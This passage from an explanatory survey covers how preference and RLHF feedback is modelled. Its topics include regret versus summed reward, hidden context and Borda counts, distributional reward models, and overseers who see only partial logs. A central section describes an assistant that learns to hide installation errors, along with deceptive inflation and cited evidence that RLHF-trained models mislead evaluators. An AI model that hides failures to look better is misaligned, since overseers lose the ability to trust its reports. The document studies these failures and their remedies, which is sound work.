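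Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching 50 people a delivery game with known rewards and collecting 1,812 preferences between short routes. They measured each model's prediction error with cross-entropy loss, on which always guessing 50 per cent scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which roughly means that the models gave people's actual answers probabilities of 54 and 57 per cent. Neither model predicted individual answers well. The rewards inferred under both models produced near-optimal driving when there was plenty of data, but regret succeeded more often when there was little.

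The regret model assumes that overseers can recognise the best action. Knox and colleagues admit that this is less likely when overseers lack expertise. Someone who can't tell whether a step in a proof is valid can hardly judge how far it fell short of the best step.

Another approach is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained groups of ten people to calculate either summed reward or regret. Both groups' answers fitted the intended model better than those of an untrained group. Only the training in summed reward carried over to a new game, perhaps because regret was too tiring to work out. But this easier rule was also less informative. In the original game, the answers of people trained in summed reward led to comparatively poor driving, even when the analysts assumed that model.

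Other models differ in what they assume the overseer knows and whether they count luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider the change in expected return, which rates buying a winning lottery ticket as good even though it was a bad decision, whereas regret measures only the decision. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes people add the reward so far to the reward they believe will follow, so the overseer needs beliefs about the future but need not know the best policy. *SP3O* (2026) likewise proposes a compromise between summed reward and regret that requires less knowledge of the environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids choosing between these models by comparing complete runs, which makes it harder to tell which steps led to the preference.

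Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the differences largely disappear for a language model that gives single answers. The differences matter more for agents that work through many steps.

### When the answers come from different people

The favourable case has one overseer with one set of returns, but developers usually pool answers from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data used to fit the score, such as who answered, what mood they were in, or which instructions they were following.

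One of their examples is a chatbot that advises on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average. But 80 per cent of the answers favour leaving it out, so the logistic rule scores leaving it out higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

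With more than two options, the fitted score doesn't simply follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to another one drawn at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity back to Zermelo and give a short proof. Let r(y) be the score of option y. At the best fit, the win rate that the scores predict for each option must equal its actual win rate:

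average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets each option have any score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins five comparisons against green and two against blue, seven in total. Blue wins three against each of the others, six in total. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours and blue would have won if nobody had been asked about green.

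The outcome therefore depends on which options the analyst includes. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer, because the number of copies can change the scores. People can also gain by lying about their rankings. If the three who like blue falsely put red last, red's total falls to four and blue wins with six.

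A Borda winner is often a compromise that few people strongly dislike, which may be what a developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that following average utility can also be dangerous, because it gives great weight to the people with the most extreme preferences. They also show that the Borda and average-utility rankings agree when hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every option, provided that distribution is not too unusual. The grant example violates this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other advice.

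Hidden context can arise even without differences between people. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), preferences vary with the question a system faces. In its example, one strategy is never the best on any single question but has the highest total utility, and the Borda count ranks another strategy above it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from the same pooled answers in every case. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows how much average utility can be lost as a result, even if each person follows the logistic rule. In an example that fits their construction, β is 5. One person in five values option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other four value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first person chooses a over any other option 99 per cent of the time and each of the other four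 does so 38 per cent of the time, which averages out at 50 per cent. Pairs that don't include a also come out at 50 per cent. The pooled answers therefore pass the cycle test perfectly and make all the options look equally good, although a has an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if β is 5, there are many options and each person answers one question, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility. The Borda winner always achieves at least about 16%. Developers usually also keep the trained system close to its starting behaviour, and then the loss from following the fitted score can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, still achieves about 40%.

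Gölz and colleagues note that many repeated answers from one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. An analyst who knew who gave each answer could then average utilities across people, but only by assuming that they all had the same β. If β varied, someone who merely answered more consistently would seem to care more.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of scores to each option instead of a single score. In one version, option a has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and the link model becomes

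P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution warns the developer that something unrecorded may be affecting the answers. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of a fixed list of scores.

They tested both on a public dataset of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the fitted models had no information about which criterion applied to each pair. The normal version attributed 47 per cent of the variation in scores to hidden context on the combined data, compared with 11 per cent on the helpfulness half alone and 23 per cent on the harmlessness half.

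The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the models scored one safe answer and one harmful one. A cautious developer can rank answers by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean, which penalises answers that may be bad by one of the two standards.

| Scoring method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
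|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking. Ranking by the mean of a distribution did worse than using a single score.

A fitted distribution is still inferred from the same pooled answers. In the example where every rate is 50 per cent, equal means fit perfectly with any standard deviations, so the method could miss the minority who love option a. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves more generally that preferences alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. For instance, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves every rate the same. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether an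 answer is good enough.

To remedy this, the paper adds information about how often each answer's score exceeds two fixed thresholds. Suppose an answer's score is above 0 in 84 per cent of cases and above 1 in 50 per cent. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean and standard deviation of 1.

An even simpler addition is to let people decline to choose. A 50 per cent split may mean that half the people firmly prefer each option, or that nobody has a preference and everyone picked at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous forced choices can't separate these cases, and that allowing abstentions reveals how many people had no strict preference.

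### Decisions made under uncertainty

People also reveal preferences through decisions they make at work. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The analyst wants to know c.

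If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

The doctor's threshold for treatment is therefore c. If she treats patients with a 12 per cent chance of a heart attack but not those with an 8 per cent chance, c is between 0.08 and 0.12. At 0.1, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If tests always showed for certain whether a patient would have a heart attack, q would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with any c between 0 and 1 would make the same decisions. Uncertainty helps reveal c, as gambles do, because it makes her weigh one error against the other.

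How many decisions does the analyst need? Suppose the estimate of c should be within ε of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It will be if the analyst sees at least one patient whose q is within ε below c and one whose q is within ε above it. Let p_c measure how common patients near the threshold are, so that each of these ranges contains at least a share p_c × ε of them. The chance of missing a given range in m decisions is at most exp(−p_c ε m). There are two ranges, so it is enough that 2 exp(−p_c ε m) ≤ δ, or

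m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and estimating c to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence takes 185 decisions. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that any method needs at least ln(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions in the worst case, so a better method could reduce the number only by a constant factor for a given δ.

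The method also works when the doctor ignores some of the data but makes the best possible use of the rest. Suppose she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the analyst knows this, the same bound holds, with the probability calculated from those two measurements. If the analyst doesn't know which data she ignores, the method needs a further technical condition, and the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

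In every version, the analyst must know the true probabilities and the doctor must minimise expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that analysts rarely know the probabilities exactly and that people often depart from expected-cost reasoning. When the assumptions hold, the method can also expose unequal treatment. An analyst could estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance and check whether the doctor applies the same threshold to both.

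## Feedback on outcomes the overseer misreads or does not see

Most of the results on preferences assume the overseer knows what happened in the cases she compares. If she has to guess, her answers reflect her guesses as well as her values. An analyst who ignores this may train a system to look good rather than to do well.

### Why hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues show how this happens with the assistant that installs software. It installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. If it tries, it can either log everything or suppress error messages, and the overseer sees only the log.

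| What happens | True return | What the log shows | Return the overseer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | −4 | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | Driver installed | −2 |
| No attempt at CUDA | 1 | Driver installed | −2 |

The last two rows produce the same log. Here the overseer thinks they are equally likely, so she values that log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1, or −2.

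Suppose half of all attempts succeed. With full logging, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the overseer values it correctly. With errors hidden, it is worth only 3, but she values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. An analyst who assumes she saw everything will infer that she likes hidden errors and train the assistant to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this naive learning.

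A more suspicious overseer can prevent this. Let p be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA, and let r be the extra harm from hiding a failure (1 in the table). Such a log then looks worth 1 − p(5 + r). Hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever this is above −4, which means

p < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, she has to be more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. In simulations with many values of p and r, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

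The problem would also disappear if she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves. She would know that this assistant always tries to install CUDA and take silence to mean failure. Lang and colleagues consider such an overseer unrealistic.

There is some evidence that real evaluators have the same problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training Christiano and colleagues used. Human approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on question answering and by 14 on programming, but the work was barely more correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes judging the work after the training. Newer models may behave differently.

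### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways naive learning can go wrong, each by comparing the learned policy with the best one on two average errors. The *overestimation error* is how far the overseer's expected return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is how far it falls short, or zero if it doesn't.

*Deceptive inflation* means the learned policy has a higher overestimation error than the best policy and also looks better to the overseer. Hiding errors is an example. It makes each failed installation look 3 points better than it is, and half the attempts fail, so its overestimation error is 1.5. The error is zero with full logging. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive anyone.

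*Overjustification* means that the learned policy has a lower underestimation error than the best policy but a lower true return. It gives up too much return to make the overseer less unfairly pessimistic. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The assistant does something similar if only 10 per cent of attempts succeed and the overseer is 90 per cent sure that a lack of output means a hidden failure. The best choice is to install the driver and stop, which has a return of 1, but she estimates its return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has a return of −2.5, which she estimates correctly. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows her that it isn't hiding anything.

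Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever naive learning picks a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better. They assume that the same events always produce the same observations. Let J be a policy's true average return, J_obs its apparent one, and E⁺ and E⁻ its overestimation and underestimation errors. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for the learned policy. Since J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, the learned policy must also have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification.

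*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the overseer's errors as it loses in true return. The assistant that hides errors gains 1.5 this way and loses 0.5 in true return.

The theorem also covers methods that train a system directly on preferences without first fitting a reward function.

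### Crediting feedback to what the overseer believed

The repair is to include the overseer's beliefs in the link model. Let B(s | o) be the probability she gives to the course of events s after seeing the observation o. The return she expects is the average of G under those probabilities:

G_B(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Her choices between observations then follow the logistic rule with G_B in place of G. An analyst who knows B can look for a return function G that explains her choices.

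Lang and colleagues compared this with naive learning in four simulated cases. Two used the CUDA example. In the other two, the assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails. A verbose option also logs success, but the user dislikes the extra output. Compared with stopping after Python, a success with default logging is worth 5, a success with verbose logging 4 and a failure −1. Half of all attempts succeed, so the best choice is to try the installation with default logging.

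| Task | Attempts that succeed | What the overseer takes silence to mean | Naive learning | Learning that models her beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs everything |
| CUDA | 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Tries, logs everything | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Stops | Uses default logging | Uses default logging |
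| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Uses verbose logging | Uses default logging | Uses default logging |

Naive learning failed in all four cases. In the third, the overseer was so trusting that the assistant got nearly full credit for a library it never tried to install. Modelling the overseer's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four. The conditions were ideal, because the learner had the simulated overseer's exact beliefs and her exact choice probabilities for every pair.

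The first case failed because her feedback leaves too much undetermined. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function is in the compatible set exactly when it equals G + H + c, where c is a constant and H meets two conditions:

- for every observation, the average of H under the overseer's beliefs is zero;
- H is itself the return function of some reward function.

The functions H make up the ambiguity. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. If the overseer thinks these two cases are equally likely, her feedback shows only that their returns average 11. Both could be 11, or success could be worth 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off. An assistant trained on the second pair of values would hide errors. The second CUDA case had the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its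 good result to luck. They also construct an example in which some return functions compatible with the feedback lead to worse behaviour than naive learning.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity, although one log can mean two things there too. The overseer interprets all the other logs correctly. Her feedback on failed NumPy installations with and without Python shows how much she values Python. Adding this value to the return from doing nothing gives the return from installing Python and stopping. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means a quiet success rather than stopping after Python, and she values that log at 4.5 more than stopping. Then a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.9, or 5, more than stopping. This inference works because returns are sums of rewards, which is the second condition on H.

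### Errors in the belief model

If the overseer is 90 per cent sure of a quiet success but the analyst thinks she is 85 per cent sure, the analyst calculates the value of a quiet success as 4.5/0.85, or about 5.3, instead of 5. If she is 10 per cent sure and the analyst assumes 5 per cent, the calculation gives 0.5/0.05, or 10, which is twice the right answer. The analyst misjudges her confidence by five percentage points both times, but the error in the result is much larger in the second case because her feedback on the silent log depends so little on the value of a quiet success.

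Lang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If there is no ambiguity and the error in B is at most some small ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most

ρ × (size of G) × Q

where Q depends only on B and the environment. Q can be very large when the overseer's beliefs barely distinguish some return functions from others. The result also limits how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one. It offers no protection when there is ambiguity, as in the CUDA example. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) carries out a related analysis for a limited number of comparisons, tracing how a wrong model of the environment distorts beliefs and then the learned reward.

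An analyst usually can't infer both a person's beliefs and their rewards from their behaviour, but can infer one if the other is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted only to win the game. With some further assumptions, the researchers could infer from the players' serves how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. An analyst might similarly estimate an overseer's beliefs from tasks where everyone agrees what success is worth, and then use those estimates on other tasks.

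That would work only if her beliefs stayed much the same, and they can be easy to change. An experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) changed people's stated preferences by influencing what they believed about an agent's abilities. Li and colleagues also object that someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which is impractical when an agent can do almost anything.

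Another approach is to give the overseer better information. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see a simulation of what happens after a conversation with a chatbot before they judge it, so they don't have to predict whether its advice will work out. This requires an accurate simulation. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining a few laborious judgments of everything that happened with many easier judgments of the log, or letting the overseer question the system about what it did. Questioning the system requires a way to get truthful answers from it, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

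### Describing beliefs by features

Lang and colleagues recognise that nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program has a vulnerability. Each sequence of events x has a list of true feature strengths, λ(x). After observing o, the overseer has a list of believed feature strengths, ε(o). When the robot hand was only in front of the ball, the true strength of "grasped" was 0 and the believed strength was 1.

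The overseer's values are a list of weights w, one for each feature. The true return and her score are

G(x) = λ(x)·w and S(o) = ε(o)·w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The analyst knows λ, ε and the scores, and wants to find G. The earlier theory is a special case in which the features are the individual steps from one state to the next.

Suppose the weights w + d fit the scores as well as w does. Then ε(o)·d must be zero for every observation, and replacing w with w + d changes the return of x by λ(x)·d. The ambiguity is therefore

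{ λ(·)·d : d is in V and ε(o)·d = 0 for every o }

where V contains all the weights that the analyst considers possible. (V must also contain all sums and multiples of its members.) Neither w nor the scores appear in this formula, so an analyst who knows what the overseer will believe about each observation can work out what her feedback will leave undetermined before collecting any of it. Some differences in the weights do no harm. A feature that can never occur may have any weight, because it never affects a return.

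Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the believed feature strengths *span* the true ones, meaning that every λ(x) is a sum of multiples of the lists ε(o). The proof is short. Suppose that for some numbers z(x, o)

λ(x) = Σ z(x, o) ε(o)

Multiplying both sides by w gives

G(x) = Σ z(x, o) S(o)

Every return is therefore a known combination of the overseer's scores. If the analyst has not ruled out any weights in advance, the condition is also necessary. When some λ(x) lies outside the span, there is a change d that affects the return of x but none of the scores.

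The overseer can be wrong about every observation and still meet this condition. But if a harmful feature can occur and she never believes it has, no one can infer from her scores how much she minds it.

### Stories for Alice

In Lang and Forré's first example, an analyst wants to know what kind of stories a child called Alice likes. Four features matter, and Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
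|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The weight on non-linear plots is the rating of story 4 minus twice the rating of story 2, or 4 − 2 = 2. The rating of story 2 then implies a weight of 1 − 2 = −1 on moral lessons. Story 1's rating implies a weight of −3 + 1 = −2 on rule-breaking, and story 3's implies a weight of 0 + 1 = 1 on scariness. Alice likes non-linear plots and scary stories, and dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking.

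The analyst can now predict Alice's rating of a story she hasn't heard. A scary story with a non-linear plot and no moral should get 2 + 1, or 3. As the proof implies, the analyst can get the same number directly from her ratings by adding −5 times the rating of story 2, the rating of story 3, and twice the rating of story 4. But spanning guarantees the right answer only when the ratings are exact. Because of the −5, if Alice had rated story 2 half a point too high, the prediction would be 2.5 points too low.

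It also matters that Alice gives ratings, because choices between stories would show only the differences between her ratings. The analyst might then take the ratings to be −2, 2, 1 and 5 instead of −3, 1, 0 and 4. Adding the same constant to every rating was harmless in the fully observed case, but here the weights would come out as −3, 1, 0 and 1, and Alice would appear to like moral lessons. The analyst would also predict that she prefers story 2 to the new story, when she actually prefers the new one. Lang and Forré show that choices are enough if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every story, but story 4 has a total of 5 and the others have 2. Alternatively, Alice could compare each story with one that has none of the features, whose return must be zero.

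In their second example, Alice never hears story 3. Her other ratings determine three of her weights as before, but not her weight on scariness. But suppose the analyst knows that a child's weight on scariness is always the opposite of her weight on moral lessons. Alice's weight on moral lessons is −1, so her weight on scariness must be 1, and three stories are enough. If the assumed rule were wrong, the analyst could not tell from the three ratings.

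### A vulnerability that nobody notices

The third example is the code example from the start, in which an evaluator misses the only vulnerability in four blocks. The evaluator believes the blocks' strengths for vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity are (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The last block's true strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1). The change d = (1, 0, 0, 0) does not affect any score but adds 1 to the return of every block with a vulnerability of strength 1.

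Suppose the evaluator's weights are −10, −2, 1 and 3, and she gives the four blocks 1, 4, 0 and 3. As before, modelling her beliefs leaves the first weight unknown. A naive analyst who knows about the vulnerability assumes that she does too. The last block then seems to show that a valid program with a vulnerability is worth 3, the same as a valid program without one, so the analyst concludes that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities at all.

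The fifth block, whose vulnerability she does notice, also has true strengths of (1, 0, 0, 1) and gets −7. Subtracting 3 gives the correct weight of −10. The naive analyst now sees two blocks with identical features but scores of 3 and −7, and can at least tell that something is wrong with the link model.

The four original blocks can also be used to check the analyst's beliefs about the evaluator. The last block's strengths, (0, 0, 0, 1), equal three times the first block's minus the third block's, so if those beliefs are right, the evaluator should give it 3 × 1 − 0, or 3. If she had noticed its vulnerability after all, she would have given it −7.

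### Covering models

Nobody has a complete list of the features an overseer cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when an analyst can use a substitute for the true model. A substitute *covers* the true model if, whatever the overseer's weights are, some weights in the substitute produce the same returns and scores.

A covering model with no ambiguity gives the right return function. Some weights in the covering model must match both the true returns and the scores, and without ambiguity, any other weights that fit the scores must produce the same returns. However, a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true model.

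Their example has a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The hand can move or press, and earns a reward only for pressing while on the button. The overseer watches from below and can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. She cares only about where the hand is relative to the button, which leaves three cases: on it, next to it, or diagonal to it. The analyst uses a more detailed model with all 16 combinations of positions, but requires combinations that are rotations or reflections of each other to have the same reward. This model covers hers, and it has no ambiguity if the analyst also knows that only pressing can be rewarded.

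Without the requirement about rotations and reflections, the detailed model still covers her model but no longer determines the return function. A reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image would never affect her scores, because she can't tell the two apart and considers them equally likely.

Lang and Forré also show that covering holds if the same linear translation from the substitute's features to the overseer's works for both the true strengths and the believed ones. The analyst doesn't need to know the translation.

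This suggests using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. When such a model reads a text, its internal activity can be written as a long list of numbers, and researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear combinations of them. Sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into features that people can interpret, rely on the same idea. Lang and Forré propose the following procedure:

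1. Give a foundation model what the overseer saw, in a way that makes its internal features reflect her beliefs.
2. Find weights on those features that predict her scores.
3. Give the model the full record of what happened and apply the same weights to get the true return.
4. Use these returns to train the system.

Suppose the overseer gives low scores to logs that show a failed installation. In step 2 the analyst finds a negative weight on the model's internal feature for failure. In step 3 the model reads the actual commands and results, including errors missing from the log, and the same weight penalises a hidden failure. In naive learning, by contrast, the reward model reads the full record from the start while it learns to predict scores that the overseer based on the log, so it can learn that hiding errors leads to better scores.

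Step 1 is easiest when the overseer would understand the information she lacks, because the analyst can show the model what she saw. If she might also misunderstand what she sees, the model has to reproduce her mistakes. For this, Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

They didn't test any of this, and they consider step 1 the most doubtful part. A model that is asked to think like a person may change its answers without changing its internal features. Some studies have found that a model's internal activity can show whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is false. On the other hand, researchers who trained a model to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments found that its internal activity also helped predict human brain activity.

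An earlier version of the model will probably have blind spots, but there is no particular reason to expect them to match the overseer's. The full model must also represent everything she cares about, including things she can't judge, such as whether a long proof is correct. The theory assumes that returns are linear in the features, that the analyst has exact scores, and that the overseer notices each kind of possible problem at least some of the time.

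Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated people whose features and beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity in advance and compare it with the method's errors. Researchers could test step 1 separately by using sparse autoencoders to check whether the adapted model's features match what an evaluator believes.

### Inferring values from other values

If an evaluator has never noticed a vulnerability, we cannot infer from her scores how much she minds vulnerabilities, but we might be able to infer it from her other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people's values are connected in ways that make many of them predictable. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values other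 things, such as staying healthy.

Statistics about other people can sometimes fill the same gap, as when a music service recommends a band the listener has never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts this will work for very personal situations or for new kinds of catastrophe, where there are no earlier cases to learn from. An AI system that can affect more of the world also needs to predict people's values about more of it.

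The main idea is that people value many things for their effects. If r(o) is how much a person values an outcome o for its own sake, its total value is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [E(xᵢ | o) − E(xᵢ | not o)]

Each term in the sum covers one thing xᵢ that o might affect. E(xᵢ | o) is the value the person expects from it if o happens, and E(xᵢ | not o) is the value she expects if o doesn't happen.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Getting vaccinated would raise her expected value from −10 to −4, so it is worth 6 to her, even if she has never thought about it. If she knew she was immune, it would be worth nothing. Conversely, if she gets vaccinated, she probably wants to avoid the flu, and so would probably value other ways of avoiding it.

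De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning misses such connections. An analyst who sees Miriam get vaccinated may infer a reward for being vaccinated. That reward fits her behaviour, but an assistant trained on it would arrange a vaccination for her even if she were immune, and would have no reason to suggest that she wash her hands.

The same reasoning could help with the evaluator who misses vulnerabilities. Suppose her other judgments show that she values a theft of customer data at −200, and she believes a vulnerability raises the chance of such a theft by 5 percentage points. The vulnerability should then have a weight of about −10. In Lang and Forré's terms, this knowledge restricts the set V of possible weights, as the rule about scariness did for Alice.

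De Font-Reaulx supports the argument with neuroscience research that explains much of human motivation by calculations of expected value, but doesn't test the method itself. The method also can't supply r(o). If someone values the survival of tigers for its own sake, for example, we can't infer that from her wish to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, but the formula allows a great many separate values of this kind.

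The method also depends on what the person believes about causes and effects, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke or act on what he would want if he knew the risks. The same question arises if the evaluator thinks vulnerabilities hardly ever lead to theft.

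## Handling what the judgments leave open

Even after an analyst has drawn every possible inference from the judgments, several values of the target may remain consistent with them, and someone still has to decide what to do. Probabilistic inversion and identifiability theory help in different ways, which are easiest to compare on a small problem.

### One problem, two answers

Suppose an AI agent has corrected a company's accounts. It fixed *a* errors (the benefit) and introduced *b* new ones (the hidden harm), where *a* and *b* could each be 0, 1 or 2. The overseers can't say which entries are wrong, but they are sure the accounts contain one fewer error than before, so *a* − *b* = 1.

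Of the nine possible pairs, only (1, 0) and (2, 1) fit, meaning the agent either fixed one error and introduced none, or fixed two and introduced one. Identifiability theory yields only this list, while probabilistic inversion also gives each pair a probability. In all the backgrounds in this table, the three values of a are equally likely, whatever b is.

| Background for b | Probability of (1, 0) | Probability of (2, 1) |
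|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 is three times as likely as 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 is three times as likely as 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All three rows reproduce the overseers' judgment exactly, and the 0.75 for (2, 1) only repeats the three-to-one ratio the analyst put in. If that ratio came from records of the agent's earlier work, 0.75 might be a good estimate, but the evidence for it would be those records, not the overseers' judgment.

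Asking how many entries the agent changed settles the matter, provided that every change either fixed an old error or made a new one. The number of changed entries is then a + b, which anyone can count by comparing the old accounts with the new. A count of 1 means (1, 0) and a count of 3 means (2, 1), whichever background the analyst started with.

### When the decision is already settled

The analyst may not need the second question. Suppose each error costs the company 1 and a review of the agent's changes costs 0.4. The review would catch any new error but not an old one the agent missed.

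| Option | Value if (1, 0) | Value if (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the changes | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the changes and review them | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The test is whether one option is best for every member of the compatible set. If U(d, x) is the value of option d when the truth is x, the analyst looks for an option d* with

U(d*, x) ≥ U(d, x) for every other option d and every compatible x

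If such an option d* exists, the background makes no difference, because averaging these inequalities over any distribution leaves d* at least as good as the rest. Keeping the changes passes this test when the only alternative is restoring the old accounts. If the company can also choose a review, no option passes, because the review is wasteful if the truth is (1, 0) and worthwhile if it is (2, 1).

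Skalse and colleagues' condition for harmless ambiguity is stricter than the decision test because it must hold for all the data the overseers could have supplied, not just the judgments they did supply. If the overseers had said that a − b = 2, only (2, 0) would fit and the company could skip the review. Whether a decision is settled can therefore depend on which answer the overseers give.

An analyst can't check every member of an infinite compatible set, but can look for the member that most favours each rival option. If no rival is better even under that member, the decision is safe. When returns are linear in the unknown weights, as in Lang and Forré's code example, this search is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve. In that example, the evaluator's scores for the original four blocks didn't constrain the weight on vulnerability. That weight doesn't affect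 a choice between two programs without vulnerabilities, but when only one of the programs is vulnerable, some compatible weights favour it and others favour the safe one.

### Bounds, averages and worst cases

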